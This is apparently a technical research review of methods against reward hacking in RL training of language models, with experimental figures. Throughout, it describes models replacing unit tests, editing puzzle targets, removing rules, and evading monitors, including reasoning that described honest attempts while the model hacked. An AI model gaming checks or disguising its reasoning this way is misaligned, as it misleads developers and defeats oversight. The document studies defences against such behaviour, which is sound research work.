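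Whether the trainer checks complete groups or single responses affects how noisy the gradient is. With centred advantages, both give the same average gradient, because it depends only on each hack's chance of being caught and the reward it then receives. With standardised advantages, the average can differ. If the trainer catches only one of the four hacks in the first example and gives it a reward of −11.5, the standard deviation rises so much that the advantages of the other three drop from +1.68 to +0.95. In LeetCode runs with that heavy penalty and a random 40% of passes checked, single checks led to much less hacking than whole-group checks. With a penalty of 0, whole-group checks did slightly better. Li and colleagues did not test single checks aimed at groups with few passes.

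### Results in two environments

In the LeetCode environment, Li and colleagues again trained a Qwen3-4B model for 40 steps, starting from a hack rate of 24%. The budget for strong checks was 33% of the passes, and caught hacks received the reflected penalty. The rates in the table are averages over the last ten steps.

| Passes checked | Hack rate in each run | Responses that replace the tests |
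|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1%, 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Groups in random order | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% | 84–95% |
| Single passes at random | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% | 91–93% |
| None | 53.4% (one run) | 98% |

Low-pass-first checking removed hacking within about ten steps and needed 1,314 to 1,385 checks per run. Random order needed 2,451 to 2,714, nearly twice as many, because hacks kept the number of passes high. At the start of training, a check in the low-pass-first runs was only 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely to catch a hack as one in the random-order runs. Each caught hack also carried more weight in the low-pass-first runs, which probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

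On new problems, models trained with random-order checking hacked in 49 to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with low-pass-first checking. Accuracy was about the same, so 40 steps of hacking had not yet measurably reduced the random-order models' skill. Late in training, these models replaced the tests in nearly all of their correct responses too. On a larger set of new problems, they replaced the tests in 99% of responses to the easiest third and 94% of responses to the hardest third. A replacement counts as a hack only when the solution is wrong, so their hack rates were 2% and 32% respectively. Measuring the hack rate only on easy problems would therefore have missed most of the learned behaviour.

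The penalty was as important as the order. In single runs, Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step. Late hacking was 46.4% with the failure reward, no better than the 42.5% they got by checking eight random groups, but 0.04% with the reflected penalty. Under the failure reward, hacking spread to prompts where most responses passed, until groups with at least 12 passes contained over 80% of the hacks. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than eight random groups.

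They repeated the comparison in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with an editable test file, using Qwen2.5-3B and a budget of 28%. The usual hack changes the target number in the solution file. In its only run, random-order checking used 69% more checks than low-pass-first checking, but late hacking was 50.1%, compared with 0.08% for low-pass-first. Hacking did reduce accuracy here, and the model trained with low-pass-first checking solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new puzzles.

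### How small can the budget be?

With a budget of 10% of the passes, low-pass-first checking failed in LeetCode, leaving late hacking at 40.2% and 45.0% in two runs. With a budget of 20%, late hacking was below 0.3% in both runs. The budget needed presumably depends on how common the hack already is, since at 10% the reversed groups could not outweigh the hacks in all the other groups.

With the small budget, raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 reduced hacking only temporarily. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by the end, and reached 44.9% within ten more steps. Standardising limits the effect of a heavier penalty. Multiplying the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1 after standardising avoids this limit, and in one run it reduced late hacking to 0.04%. That run used 456 checks, whereas a failed run that checked the same percentage of passes used 801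 because it produced more passes.

Choosing groups by more than their number of passes could save further checks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study a related problem, in which a model trains on its own majority answers and the trainer can buy the true answers to some questions. They measure the value of a true answer by how much it changes the group's advantages:

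$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

Here $A$ is the list of advantages computed from the true answer, and $\tilde A$ is the list computed from the majority answer. If the majority is right, $s$ is zero and obtaining the true answer does not change the advantages.

Li and colleagues ranked groups in Countdown-Code by the same gap, computed from the strong verifier's labels. The ranking matched low-pass-first checking on hacking and accuracy with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups where the gap was zero. A trainer cannot use this ranking in practice, because computing the gap requires the labels that the ranking is meant to avoid collecting. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, uses small classifiers to predict the gap from response lengths, the spread of answers and the model's hidden states. With answers to 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat training on majority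 answers alone. Its classifiers would need a separate test on hacks, because the model might learn to evade them as it can evade a probe.

Another way to work within the budget is to train only on the groups that the strong verifier checked. In one Countdown-Code run, this kept hacking near zero. But responses became about 50% longer, and 34% of the answers to new puzzles were unusable, nearly all because they hit the length limit.

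### Predicting a run from its starting state

The sum of the hacks' advantages can also serve as a forecast. Li and colleagues took the model at the start of a run, sampled responses to about 1,000 prompts, labelled them and calculated

$$J_H = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{hacks}} A_i$$

under the planned checks and penalty. A negative value predicts late hacking below 2%, and a positive value predicts late hacking of at least 10%. The forecast was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. It correctly separated the 10% budget from the 20% budget, for example. The three recorded forecasts that missed ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%.

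This is useful evidence that the algebra holds in real training, though 33 of 39 overstates its strength. Many of the runs repeated one method with a different seed. Six runs checked every pass with the reflected penalty, which in these environments prevents $J_H$ from being positive. Li and colleagues also did not compare the forecast with a simpler rule, such as predicting success whenever the trainer checks at least 20% of passes in low-pass-first order.

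The size of $J_H$ was a poor guide to late hacking. A rule that checked parts of groups made $J_H$ more negative than low-pass-first checking did. But in a LeetCode run that started with more hacking and had a 20% budget, late hacking was 47.8% with this rule and 31.3% with low-pass-first checking. One possible reason is noise, because a single update depended heavily on which of several similar hacks received the penalty. Another is that $J_H$ counts advantages but ignores how changes to one response affect the others.

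### Imitating a full check

If checking every pass would work, a trainer might try to reproduce its average effect from a random sample. The standard statistical method is inverse-propensity weighting, which enlarges each observed correction to make up for the ones not observed. If the strong verifier checks each pass with probability $p$, a caught hack receives

$$a + \frac{c-a}{p}$$

and an unchecked hack keeps the reward $a$. In Countdown-Code, $a = 1.2$, $c = -0.8$ and $p = 0.28$, so a caught hack receives −5.94. The average reward of a hack is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as with a full check.

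Centred advantages are linear in the rewards, so their averages also match those of a full check. Standardising breaks this match, because no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. If the strong verifier catches one hack in a group of four hacks and four failures, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42, the other three hacks still get +0.59 each, and the failures get +0.17 each.

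The sum of the hacks' advantages, divided by the group size and averaged over the number of hacks caught, is +0.016, compared with −0.468 for a full check and +0.468 for no check. The weighting was meant to reverse the push toward hacking, but it leaves almost no push in either direction. That is still better than checking the whole group with probability 0.28 and using the ordinary reflected penalty, which gives +0.206. Inverse-propensity weighting therefore helps when advantages are standardised, but it no longer imitates a full check.

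The experimental results match this calculation. Inverse-propensity weighting kept late hacking below 1% in all three Countdown-Code runs with centred advantages, but one run with standardised advantages ended at 19.1%. Even the successful runs solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new puzzles than runs with low-pass-first checking. The lack of standardisation does not explain this gap, because low-pass-first checking was even more accurate with centred advantages. Answers cut off at the length limit do not explain it either, because only 9 of 1,779 became correct when the model was allowed to finish them.

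Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a different correction in October 2026, in a blog post on coding agents. It applies the weighting after standardising and to a whole group at once. Let $A^w$ be the advantages from the training verifier's rewards, $A^F$ those after a full check, and $q$ the probability of checking the group. A checked group receives

$$\hat A = A^w + \frac{1}{q}\,(A^F - A^w)$$

while an unchecked group keeps $A^w$. In the group with four hacks and 12 failures, a hack has $A^w = +1.68$ and $A^F = -1.68$. If $q = 1/3$, it gets −8.38 when the trainer checks the group and +1.68 otherwise, which averages −1.68. The method therefore has the same expected update as a full check even with standardised advantages, but individual updates vary widely. The trainer must also switch off any later normalisation, which would shrink the −8.38 again.

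Sakib and colleagues worked with recorded agent runs and did not train a model. To make their estimate less noisy, they favour checking groups with more passes, the opposite of the low-pass-first order. They aim to estimate the full check accurately, whereas Li and colleagues want each check to discourage hacking as much as possible.

In LeetCode, the group-level correction worked about as well as low-pass-first checking, with late hacking of 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2%. It also suppressed hacking in one run with a 10% budget, where ordinary low-pass-first checking failed. In Countdown-Code, it reduced late hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but accuracy on new puzzles was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with low-pass-first checking.

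A full check has the same expected update on a given batch as the group-level correction, and its accuracy stayed within about two points of low-pass-first checking. The correction's accuracy loss must therefore come from its randomness and how it distributes the checks. Checking groups with few passes more often recovered most of the loss in one run. However, Li and colleagues chose the checking probabilities using 5,250 strong labels, compared with 1,498 checks during the run itself. The group-level correction is attractive for very small budgets, but a trainer with enough checks for the low-pass-first order would do better to use that order despite its bias.

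### Correcting the gradient instead of the rewards

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and add a separate correction to the update. The simplest version estimates the gradient of the hack rate from checked responses and moves the weights in the opposite direction. This can also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same weights as the hacks.

Suppose the model has two weights. The probability of a correct response has gradient $(3, -1)$, and the probability of a hack has gradient $(3, 1)$. Raising the first weight makes both more likely, while raising the second makes hacks more likely and correct responses less likely. The two gradients sum to $(6, 0)$, which is the gradient of the acceptance rate. Moving the weights against the hack gradient, in the direction $(-3, -1)$, lowers the hack probability at a rate of 10 and the correct probability at a rate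 of 8.

Their projected audit correction first removes the part of the hack gradient that points along the acceptance gradient:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here $g$ is the acceptance gradient, $h$ is the hack gradient and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the example, $u = (0, -\lambda)$, which lowers the hack probability at a rate of $\lambda$ and raises the correct probability at the same rate, leaving their sum unchanged. The ordinary update still raises each at a rate of 18, so hacks become rarer only if $\lambda$ exceeds 18, although any positive $\lambda$ shifts the balance towards correct responses.

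The formal guarantee assumes exact gradients, a strong enough correction and checks that cover every hack the policy might produce. Partial coverage can be enough if the estimated direction still opposes hacking. Moya and colleagues estimate this direction by dividing each checked hack's contribution by its probability of being checked. Because they do not standardise the result within groups, the estimate remains correct on average, but it is noisy when those probabilities are small.

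In their digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO left 2.2% of responses correct. The projected correction raised this to 97.2% when they checked every pass and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Checking a quarter took an average of 72 checks per run instead of 293. The correction without projection did equally well or slightly better by the end, reaching 98.4% with full checks and 96.1% with a quarter. Projection helped earlier in training. With full checks, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

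The method did poorly when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model in one step, so they adapted the projection to the scaling that AdamW applies to each weight. The next table compares one run of each method from the same starting model. Every method except the full check had a budget of 28% of the passes.

| Method | Late hack rate | Late correct rate | Strong checks |
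|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass-first, reflected penalty | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Full check, reflected penalty | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, centred | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Group-level correction | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Projected correction, adapted | 64.8% | 18.1% | 2,006 |
| Same correction without projection | 15.2% | 26.5% | 1,639 |

Both versions of the gradient correction keep the original rewards, so every GRPO step still reinforces hacks. Projection then prevents the correction from directly opposing that reinforcement. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues made each correction at least as large as the optimiser's step, which may explain why it was strong enough there. The adapted version has no guarantee and was run only once, so the comparison is not a fair test of the original method. It does show that the success in the digit task may not carry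 over to a larger model without careful tuning.

### When the strong verifier makes mistakes

All of these experiments were small and used a strong verifier that made almost no errors. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters for 40 steps, starting after hacking had already become common, and Moya and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that hacking does not return over longer runs or that the same budget works for larger models. In both of the larger test environments, it was also practical to run the strong verifier on every pass, so the budget was an experimental choice.

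The strong verifier's errors would matter more if it were an expensive judge model or a hurried human reviewer. Low-pass-first checking sends it the lone passes on hard prompts, including the rare correct solutions that are most useful for training. In a group of 16, wrongly rejecting such a solution changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. If the strong verifier rejects 20% of correct lone passes, their average advantage falls to +2.25, and at 50% it is zero. Zhang's audit of the stricter Python tests found rejections of this kind.

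A hack that the strong verifier always accepts would keep its full advantage while the penalty removed its competitors. Li and colleagues expect training to push the policy towards such blind spots, as it does towards the blind spots of monitors. Low-pass-first checking does not prevent this, because a new hack that passes both verifiers looks like a correct solution to a hard problem and receives the largest advantage GRPO can give.

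## Changing the update or the prompt instead of the reward

A trainer can also leave the task reward alone and change how far the policy moves, how much each response counts in the update, which weights are updated, or what the prompt tells the model to do. Most of these methods keep a monitor's verdict out of the reward, because training on that verdict could teach the model to evade the monitor. But the training verifier still cannot distinguish hacks from correct responses, so the methods need another source of information about which responses are hacks, and some have very little.

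### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty takes its outside information from the reference model. If the policy could take any shape, the best compromise between a pass/fail reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ would be

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The odds of passing rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is the same for every passing response, so the ratio of hacks to correct responses on each prompt stays as it was in the reference model. GRPO's standardisation changes the factor but not the ratio, because it also gives all passing responses to a prompt the same advantage.

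The penalty therefore helps on prompts that the reference model usually passed honestly, but not on prompts it rarely passed. Suppose the reference model passes each of two prompts once in 1,000 attempts, one always with a correct solution and the other always with a hack. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is 148, and both pass rates rise to 13%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, and both rise to 96%. Any penalty that holds back the hack holds back the rare correct solution just as much. Real training also stops short of this optimum and shares weights between prompts, so hacks can become more common relative to correct solutions during training.

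Moya and colleagues argue more generally that their impossibility result for selective control also applies to regularisers, because a regulariser constrains the update using only the policy and the verifier.

The penalties people use may also be too weak to prevent hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute's replication study, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The prompt described ways to fool the tests and asked the model not to use them. They tried penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack with most of these penalties. The formula predicts this, since even $\beta = 0.02$ gives a factor of $e^{50}$.

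A 32-billion-parameter model trained without the KL penalty discussed the hack in its reasoning. With $\beta = 0.02$, the model still hacked, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt, which would mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning. This may be because long reasoning contributes many tokens to the KL distance, while the hack contributes only a few.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the penalty's drawbacks and what it prevents. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems with Dr. GRPO. The correctness reward came either from a rule that compared the final answer with the true one, or from a small judge model that was also given the true answer and returned a score from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

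| Regulariser | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, with no benefit. With the judge's reward, training without a regulariser ruined the larger model's accuracy, which had been 37.5% before training. In the judge runs without a regulariser, Ackermann and colleagues saw surplus brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model. It raised the smaller model's score by 3.5 points, which is within the spread of the three seeds.

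### Does a flat maximum mean an honest one?

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, uses no outside information at all. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective:

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2$$

The trainer estimates the extra term by computing the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once after a tiny step along the first gradient. This lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

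The idea is that hacks of a learned reward often occur at sharp peaks in the score, where a small change to the response changes the score a lot. The true reward presumably varies more smoothly. Assuming it does, Ackermann and colleagues prove that sharp peaks indicate an inaccurate reward model, but their proof covers continuous actions, not text. In the judge runs, the gradient did grow when hacking began.

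A pass/fail verifier is a harder case. Take a prompt that the model can pass only by hacking, in the toy case where the gradient of the pass rate is $p(1-p)$. The regularised push on the log-odds of a pass is then

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,1 - 2\gamma\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\big]$$

The bracket is below 1 while fewer than half of the responses pass and above 1 once more than half do. The regulariser therefore slows the hack at first and then speeds it up. Once every response is a hack, the gradient is zero and the maximum is perfectly flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but wrong maxima, and that watching the gradient's size could then mislead a developer. They did not see this in their experiments.

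They also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On a summarisation task with a learned reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute the gain to flatter maxima. But their analysis shows that $i$ rounds of training have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/i$. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, a second round would multiply the odds by 148 again and raise the hack's probability from 13% to 96%. Resets therefore suit a reward model whose errors are sharp and local, but they remove the restraint on a hack that a test suite reliably accepts.

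### STAR-GRPO: comparing two scores before computing the baseline

Scoring every response a second time gives more to go on. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, compare the training score with a second score, the anchor, and treat a response as unreliable if the training score is much higher. In their medical experiment, both scores run from 0 to 1, and a response with a gap of $D$ has reliability

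$$w = \exp\big(-2\,\max(D/0.1 - 1.645,\ 0)\big)$$

A response that scores 0.8 in training and 0.7 on the anchor keeps full weight. If the anchor score is 0.6, the weight falls to 0.49, and at 0.4 it is below 0.01.

Like the penalty in Advantage Modification, the weight has to be applied before normalisation. Suppose one response in a group of eight has a high reward and a reliability of 0.1, while the other seven have a reward of 0 and are fully reliable.

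| Method | Suspicious response | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRPO, advantage then multiplied by reliability | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Mean and standard deviation weighted by reliability | +0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most +0.10 | at most 0.01 below zero |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by 8 instead of 7. Weighting the mean and standard deviation reduces the penalty on the seven honest failures, but it also shrinks the standard deviation, which enlarges the suspicious response's advantage. STAR-GRPO instead estimates the group's centre with a method that limits the influence of extreme values, and uses one scale for the whole batch. It then multiplies each advantage by a factor based on the response's reliability and the group's average reliability, so a group full of doubtful rewards gets a small update or none.

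In the medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model against a rubric, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor score without seeing the rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the results. Claude scored the model trained with STAR-GRPO higher than the one trained with GRPO (0.317 against 0.271), although its training score was slightly lower (0.549 against 0.564). GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude did not on 22.0% of the criteria with STAR-GRPO and 24.6% with GRPO. Tian and colleagues report only one figure per method. They also did not train a model on the average of the two scores, so the gain may come from having a second judge, and the weighting may add little.

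Their other experiment also gives no sign that the weighting helped. The reward model could score either a response's text or its raw token numbers, which stand for different words in the reward model's vocabulary. Ordinary GRPO trained on the raw-number score raised it from −1.9 to 9.6, and responses filled the 2,048-token limit. STAR-GRPO used the text score as its reward and the gap between the two scores to estimate reliability, and the text score rose by 1.78. Ordinary GRPO on the text score alone raised it by 3.24, with much shorter responses. Each method was run only once, and these last two averaged the loss differently, so the result doesn't show that the weighting is harmful.

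With a pass/fail verifier and a strict anchor, a detected hack would have a gap of 1 and a reliability near zero. STAR-GRPO would then almost discard the hack, and as with discarding, the update would never push against hacking directly. It also needs the second score for every response, so it can't be used when strong checks are scarce. If an exploit fools both scorers equally, the gap stays at zero, and Tian and colleagues prove that no method based on the gap can overcome this.

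### SignCert-PO: how easily an advantage changes sign

A learned reward model contains some information about its own reliability. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. Such a model typically computes a list of features $h$ from the response and multiplies it by a list of weights $v$ to get the score. The centred advantage is then $v \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. Moving $v$ by a distance $\epsilon$ shifts this by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, so the smallest move that can flip the sign is

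$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.5, but their features lie 1 and 5 units from the average, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the typical response's advantage shrinks to +0.30, while the unusual one's becomes −0.50. The method sets $\epsilon$ to reverse a fixed share of the batch's advantages, starting with the least certain. In one set of runs, this share was 40%. Unusual responses can lose their credit this way even when they are correct.

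Ono and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. A 1-billion-parameter model won 60.0% of the comparisons when trained with SignCert-PO and 21.0% when trained with Dr. GRPO, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 5.4 points over three seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO were nearly equal, at 66.0% and 66.9%, and another method reached 78.3%. They tuned every method on the win rate they report, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do. SignCert-PO added almost no computing time. It still needed a KL penalty, because at $\beta = 0.001$ the true reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

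All of these experiments used learned reward models. The formula does not apply to programmatic checks, because a test suite has no feature weights to perturb. With pass/fail rewards and the group mean as the baseline, every pass has a positive advantage and every failure a negative one if the group contains both, so the sign is only as reliable as the verdict. A developer could still look for fragile verdicts by varying the tests. In the median example, adding one number to a test list would expose the function that works only for odd lengths. But someone would have to supply the correct median of the new list, which is new information about correctness.

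### Gradient routing

Gradient routing uses a monitor, as penalties and discarding do, but the monitor's flags determine which weights learn from a response. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, froze a language model and added two small sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete later. Both are active when the model generates responses in the hackable environment. Training then works as follows:

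1. An unflagged response updates both sets.
2. A flagged response updates only the set that will be deleted. Its gradient counts double, so that routing doesn't weaken the overall push towards the hack.
3. In a separate anchor environment, usually one without hacks, the model runs with only the permanent set and updates that.
4. After training, the developer deletes the other set.

Flagged hacks keep their full reward, so the model gains nothing by disguising them.

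The baseline needs adjusting because flagged hacks no longer update the permanent neurons. In a group of eight with two flagged hacks, one correct solution and five failures, ordinary GRPO gives the correct solution an advantage of +1.21 and each failure −0.72. The advantages that still update the permanent neurons sum to −2.42, and Ward and colleagues found that such a surplus of negative advantages made training less stable. They therefore compute the mean from unflagged responses only, which changes the advantages to +1.61 and −0.32 and brings the sum back to zero. For the permanent neurons, this is the same as discarding the hacks, but the deletable neurons keep learning them.

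The main test used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with an editable test file. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but it missed two other hacks: removing the rule that each number must be used once, and swapping in an easier puzzle. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its responses, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacks.

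With routing, up to 38% of responses replaced the test during training. After the deletion, the model hacked in 1.6% of responses (standard error 0.4 points over eight seeds), compared with 4.7% before training. In a version without loopholes, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. Deleting the neurons without first routing the updates left a hack rate of about 22%.

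Ward and colleagues suggest that undetected hacks did not spread because a model that already earns its reward through detected hacks is under less pressure to discover others. In their setup this must work mainly by making undetected hacks rare, because one that does occur can be strongly reinforced. If a group contains 14 flagged hacks, one undetected hack and one failure, the adjusted baseline is 0.5 and the undetected hack gets an advantage of +2.0, all of which reaches the permanent neurons. Ordinary GRPO would give it +0.25. The deletable neurons may also make hacks of every kind more likely, leaving less for the permanent neurons to learn, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for such mechanisms limited.

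Routing sometimes failed in their experiments with a 135-million-parameter model. In one of six toy environments, the model answered sums and earned extra reward for using words such as "indeed" and "actually". Routing worked when the monitor caught "indeed", which was by far the most common of these words before training. When the monitor caught only the others, the final model still hacked in about 60% of responses. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every prompt, so it produced no correct responses to learn from. Task performance was often lower with routing than with a penalty. Without the anchor updates, it fell to almost zero in two of the six environments, though leaving them out made no significant difference in Countdown-Code.

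The evidence beyond these settings is thin. In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on recorded agent runs with only a fifth of the hacks labelled. It hacked on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt asked it to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30%. But the experiment used one seed and no reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning runs, the monitors were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail. These results don't show how often routing would beat a penalty in an ordinary run.

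### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. The developer adds text to the training prompt that permits or requests the hack, then removes it after training. The outside information is what the prompt writer knows about the hack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the bad behaviour out of ordinary prompts, so that the model learns to hack when asked instead of whenever it can.

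If the prompt makes 15 of the 16 responses in a group hack successfully, each hack has a centred advantage of only +0.06, compared with +0.94 for a lone hack. This suggests that training would reinforce each hack only weakly. But a correct solution in that group would also get just +0.06, so the model would learn little about the task.

The results vary widely. Khalifa and colleagues had near-total success in Countdown-Code with a prompt that spelled out which function to override and how. *Steering RL Training* tried several system prompts in the LeetCode environment, with three runs each. The prompts ranged from an instruction to care only about passing the tests to an exact description of the loophole. After the prompt was removed, some runs showed little hacking, while in others the model had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that combined the instruction with the description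 protected best, but it also reduced coding performance most. Describing the loophole exactly also gives less protection against hacks that the developer hasn't thought of.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports similar instability on coding tasks. After inoculation, average hack rates under four test prompts ranged from 23% to 45%, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 percentage points. The prompt with the lowest average also had the largest standard deviation, so a single run with a low hack rate would be weak evidence that the method works.

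These results do not contradict the finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced the spread from hacking to other kinds of misbehaviour, because a model can keep hacking its tests without becoming harmful in other ways.

Ward and colleagues compared inoculation with gradient routing in Countdown-Code. When every prompt was hackable, inoculation reduced hacking less than gradient routing did, and the model solved fewer puzzles. When changes to the test or the puzzle had no effect on half of the prompts, the two methods did equally well on both measures. Only a correct solution could pass on those prompts, so the model could still learn the task while it hacked the rest. Developers using inoculation should therefore mix in tasks where the known hack cannot pass the verifier.
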